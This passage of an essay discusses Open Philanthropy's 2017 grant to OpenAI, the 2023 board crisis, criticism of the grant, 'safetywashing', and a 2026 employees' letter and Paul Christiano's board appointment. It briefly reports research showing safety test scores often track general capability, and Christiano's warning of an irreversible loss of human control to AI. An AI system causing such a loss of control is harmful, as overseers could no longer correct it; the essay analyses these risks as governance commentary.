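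A commenter under *OpenAI announces new members to board of directors* blamed the directors' defeat on their silence. The directors had not explained themselves to the staff, or fully to the interim chief executive they had just appointed, and the commenter thought this "lost them legitimacy both internally and externally". They might have won if they had prepared their case.

The ties also damaged the AI-risk community's reputation. In *Sam Altman returning as OpenAI CEO in principle*, readers argued over whether to describe the departing directors as effective altruists. One pointed out that they also sat on the boards of important effective altruist organisations, and that their performance at OpenAI surely had implications for their work there. People had discussed in 2017 what the lab might gain from the community's good name, but few had considered how that name might suffer if the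 community's people used their power and lost.

### The defence of the grant

Moskovitz gave the fullest account of what Karnofsky's board seat achieved. He wrote that Karnofsky had been "holding space for safety and governance concerns" and encouraging OpenAI's other leaders to spend time on them. He wasn't sure what else he could legally share, and he thought it was hard to establish what any single director changes. Another commenter remembered one of Karnofsky's colleagues saying that the grant had led to good changes she wasn't free to describe.

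Outsiders could see the name on the list of directors but had to take the benefits on trust, although this reticence isn't suspicious.

Karnofsky defended the grant in an interview before the board crisis, Dwarkesh Podcast's *Holden Karnofsky — History's most important century*. He accepted that OpenAI had helped to speed up AI and create hype about it, and that faster progress leaves less time to prepare. But he thought OpenAI had also set good precedents and cared more about the risks than the company that would probably have existed in its place. The transcript is unclear where he ranks the grant. He seems to place it among neither the better nor the worse ones, but he may have said it was one of the better ones.

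His comparison with another company defends OpenAI's existence but does little to justify the grant, because Moskovitz was sure that OpenAI would have started without it. Karnofsky recognised the difference. He said the grant was largely about "getting to be part of their early decision making", and that this had brought benefits, though he didn't name any. He also described how Open Philanthropy tried to avoid doing harm. It studied the possible downsides of a large grant until further study seemed pointless, then went ahead if it still expected more good than harm.

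In 2023, a commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum defended the OpenAI grant more boldly, calling it quite likely the best Open Philanthropy had ever made. He argued that the money was small and that the board seat had helped make OpenAI pay more attention to alignment. The main harm he could imagine was that the grant served as an implicit endorsement, which led effective altruists to take jobs at OpenAI. He guessed that people with effective altruist motives had brought advanced AI forward by six months to three years, and that the effect of the money was tiny in comparison.

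He therefore agreed with the critics about how the grant might have done harm. He still thought it had probably done good overall, because those employees also did safety work and gained influence, and because most of them would have worked at OpenAI without the grant. If the grant accounted for a tenth of their effect, then by his own figures it brought advanced AI forward by between 18 days and about three and a half months. The tenth is only an illustration and his range is a guess, but a defender who reasons this way can't treat the harm from the endorsement as trivial.

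A critic of the grant thought the endorsement was a distraction and that the danger lay in speeding up the race. A defender replied that if the grant had made the race 0.001 per cent faster and OpenAI 5 per cent more focused on alignment, he would consider that an excellent trade. Another participant thought the true acceleration was far greater, though nobody had measured either the acceleration or the change in OpenAI's focus.

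For a while the bargain seemed to have produced a concrete result. In July 2023 OpenAI promised a new alignment team a fifth of the computing power it had secured so far, to be used over four years. One commenter said the grant had been worthwhile. Another replied that the computing used to train leading models was growing about 4.2-fold a year. If OpenAI's total supply grew as fast, it would be about 311 times larger after four years, and a fifth of the 2023 supply would be less than 0.1 per cent of the new total.

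In May 2024, less than a year after the team was formed, its two leaders, Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned and OpenAI dissolved it. Leike, who had worked with Christiano on the backflip experiment of 2017, wrote that safety at OpenAI had "taken a backseat to shiny products". His judgement deserves more weight than an outsider's because he had seen the work from inside and gave up a senior job, though he had also lost an argument about resources. The promise made in 2023 turned out to be poor evidence of what a director had achieved by 2021.

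### Fowler's case that the mistake was foreseeable

The same month, Stephen Fowler argued on LessWrong that the grant had been a bad decision on what people knew in 2017. He put it roughly like this:

1. OpenAI was clearly not giving safety enough priority over capabilities.
2. This was the outcome to expect, because people rarely give up enormous profits and power to keep a promise that nobody can enforce.
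3. Decision-makers who face no consequences for terrible decisions have too little reason to avoid them.
4. Those who recommended the grant should therefore have no further part in decisions about AI safety.

He named Karnofsky and Christiano in particular, while admitting that he knew nothing of Open Philanthropy's internal workings.

When readers pressed him on what harm the grant had actually done, he said it had let OpenAI "safety-wash" its product, although he couldn't tell how much this had mattered. He also thought the relationship had led people to work at OpenAI, based on what he had seen at conferences and on job boards. He estimated that $30 million could have funded an organisation of MIRI's size for about a decade at its 2017 budget, or four years at its 2020 budget.

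One objection to Fowler's point about companies and profit was that OpenAI was a non-profit in 2017. He replied that non-profits also seek wealth and power, and that anyone funding a group that wants to build AGI should expect unusually strong temptations. This is a good reply, but it supports caution rather than certainty. Open Philanthropy could reasonably have thought that a charity with a friendly board was the best available protection against those temptations.

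Fowler also cited the board's failure to remove Altman as evidence that the grant had achieved little. A critic replied that when the board acted, prediction markets gave a substantial chance that Altman would stay away, and that if the outcome was uncertain even then, nobody could have known it in 2017. Others thought that the grant was sound and that Open Philanthropy's mistake came later, when it let its influence on the board lapse without trying hard to keep it.

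Participants also disagreed more broadly about punishing failure. If funders lose their positions whenever a risky grant goes badly, they will choose safe grants, and nobody will blame them for the good ones they never made. One participant suggested treating a funder who wastes money differently from one who funds something with a clear risk of serious harm. Karnofsky's comparison with venture capital had covered only the first kind of failure. Another participant wanted to look at how leaders had handled disagreement. A leader who says that a decision is difficult and turns out to be wrong deserves more patience than one who dismissed objections.

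By that standard Karnofsky does fairly well. He had publicly called the grant a big risk and answered questions about it. But the critics still had a grievance, which one reader explained after asking who had said in 2017 that the grant was a mistake. Hoffman had said so at length, but the reader was new to the field then, and remembered assuming that respected people with more experience must have subtle reasons they had no time to explain to him. By 2024 he wished that he and everyone else had spoken up more. His recollection is better evidence for Hoffman's charge that ties to OpenAI softened criticism than anything Hoffman could offer at the time.

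Another commenter accused Karnofsky of "misleading people about how prosocial OpenAI was likely to be" simply by being on its board. "Misleading" is too strong a word, since Open Philanthropy had published its reasons. But people who knew only that an effective altruist was on the board could easily have drawn the wrong conclusion.

### What former staff could say

Contracts were another reason for silence, along with friendship, funding and the hope of influence. In May 2024 journalists revealed that OpenAI had required departing employees to promise never to disparage it, and that those who refused risked losing equity they had already earned. OpenAI dropped the practice once it became public.

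When someone had asked Karnofsky about such agreements in 2022, he said he didn't know whether OpenAI used them and that he hadn't signed one. Some of Fowler's readers thought he should have found out, since he still knew people there. He had left the board by then and had no formal right to an answer, but he had justified a grant by its influence on governance, which was arguably a reason to ask.

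The agreements make it harder to tell what former employees thought of OpenAI before 2024. An outsider might have taken it as a good sign that few of them attacked the company, but some had a large sum of money at stake. Others kept quiet because of competition between labs. In the 2021 discussion, a researcher who had left OpenAI for DeepMind two years earlier wrote that insiders with a bad impression felt "both constrained and conflicted" about public statements, and that this applied to him.

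### "Safetywashing"

The word Fowler used had by then been on LessWrong for about two years. Scholl published his post there on 1 July 2022, modelling the term on "greenwashing", in which companies exaggerate their care for the environment. He had searched for the word first and found little. But a reader who had worked in AI ethics in 2018 recalled hearing it often then, mostly on Twitter and Slack, so Scholl may have popularised it rather than invented it. *Beware safety-washing*, on the Effective Altruism Forum, was already a finished draft when its writer noticed Scholl's post.

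Hoffman's complaint in 2017 was mainly about the funder. The term "safetywashing" shifted the blame to labs, since people who use it are usually complaining about a lab's own claims. Toner's appointment shows how the two complaints can overlap, because Karnofsky's departure made room for a respected newcomer and OpenAI then advertised that she had joined.

A commenter on *Beware safety-washing* doubted the comparison with greenwashing. The commenter argued that anyone can measure a company's carbon emissions, but nobody knows the correct approach to AI safety, so it is hard to say objectively that a lab is doing it wrong. The post had cited talk about unbiased and inoffensive AI as an example of safetywashing, but the commenter thought that making today's systems harmless was quite relevant to making future ones harmless. Christiano and Constantin had a similar disagreement in 2017 about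 whether Christiano's work addressed the real problem.

Ren and colleagues measured how closely AI models' scores on supposed safety tests followed the models' general capability. As their measure of general capability, they used the single factor that best accounted for the differences between many models' scores on standard tests. Scores on many of the safety tests followed this factor closely, so a lab could do better on those tests just by building a more capable model, and could report the result as progress in safety.

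This is a useful check on one claim, but it wouldn't have settled the argument over the grant, because even excellent safety research can lead people to trust a lab more than it deserves.

### Karnofsky in 2025

Karnofsky joined Anthropic in 2025. That July he recorded another interview with Rob Wiblin, which 80,000 Hours published as *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*. Wiblin said that he and many others felt "duped and burned" by OpenAI, which he thought had kept perhaps 40 per cent of its early promises. He asked why anyone should trust Anthropic to do better.

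Karnofsky declined to share his opinions about OpenAI. He did say that people who rely on any AI company because of one governance mechanism or one promise about safety are setting themselves up for disappointment. He thought they should look at everything the company has done and compare it with its competitors, or else trust no AI company at all.

This is sensible advice, but it is hard to reconcile with the way many people had interpreted his own seat on OpenAI's board. In 2018 he told Wiblin's listeners that OpenAI's leaders were passionately committed to safety. In 2025 he told them to judge a lab by its decisions, which they could follow in the news. He still vouched for Anthropic, saying that he knew its founders extremely well, but added that he was married to its president and could not be neutral.

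Karnofsky also described the recruiting advantage that safety work may bring as a benefit, though critics had complained about it. The effort a company spends on safety is what he and Wiblin called a "safety tax", but it may attract better staff, whose talent then gives the company more room for that effort. In the extracts that Wiblin published, Karnofsky hoped for a "race to the top", in which a company seen as responsible recruits more easily and its rivals have to compete on responsibility.

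When Wiblin asked what would happen if Anthropic dropped out of the race, Karnofsky widened the question to everyone who thinks AI is very dangerous. If they all stayed away from AI companies, he said, progress would slow a little, mainly because there is "a bunch of talent that works on capabilities motivated by safety". He thought the world would be worse off overall, because less careful people would get their investors and many of their jobs. The critics of 2017 had only suspected that concern about safety was drawing people into capabilities research. Karnofsky, who had better access to the labs than almost any of them, assumed it was true and defended the result.

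The weakness in his race to the top is that companies have to compete only on what recruits can see. Companies will improve their conduct if recruits can judge it, but if recruits rely on reputation and famous colleagues, companies can compete by hiring famous colleagues. Karnofsky did acknowledge a similar danger, that alignment research itself might give people a false sense of security, and he accepted that his own work could turn out to have done harm.

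### The employees' letter and Christiano's return

In July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed a letter called "Pacing the Frontier", which both Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed. Someone who had joined a lab to influence it could cite the letter as some evidence that this had worked. The few worried researchers of 2017 had become a group that spoke publicly and was too large for managers to ignore.

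A critic could answer that the endorsements made the companies look responsible without requiring much of them. Both readings may be correct. Lab founders also signed the open letter of 2015, which bound nobody. The number of signatures doesn't show how independent the employees were or how much a company's endorsement meant. An employee's signature shows more independence if the employee .signed without knowing that the employer would approve, and a company's endorsement means more if the company then gives up something it would otherwise have kept, such as a release date.

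Two months later Christiano returned to OpenAI as a director. Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* (2026) describes him as a former adviser to the federal government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation who had led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021. He also joined OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, which has the final say over new models, according to Jordan News' *OpenAI Appoints AI Safety Researcher Paul Christiano to Its Board* (2026).

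Christiano did not vouch for OpenAI. According to Jordan News, he warned that fast progress could soon lead to a catastrophic and irreversible loss of human control, and that the industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce this risk to an acceptable level. In 2017 one of Hoffman's readers had wanted worried people at OpenAI to make their disapproval public, and Christiano came closer to doing so than Karnofsky ever had. Outsiders can also watch how the committee uses its power over releases, since a delayed or cancelled model is easier to see than a boardroom conversation.

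More people still hear about an appointment than about its details. Axios reported that Christiano was joining the boards of both OpenAI and its non-profit. The non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, said that he would be a full member of its board but only a non-voting observer on the company's.
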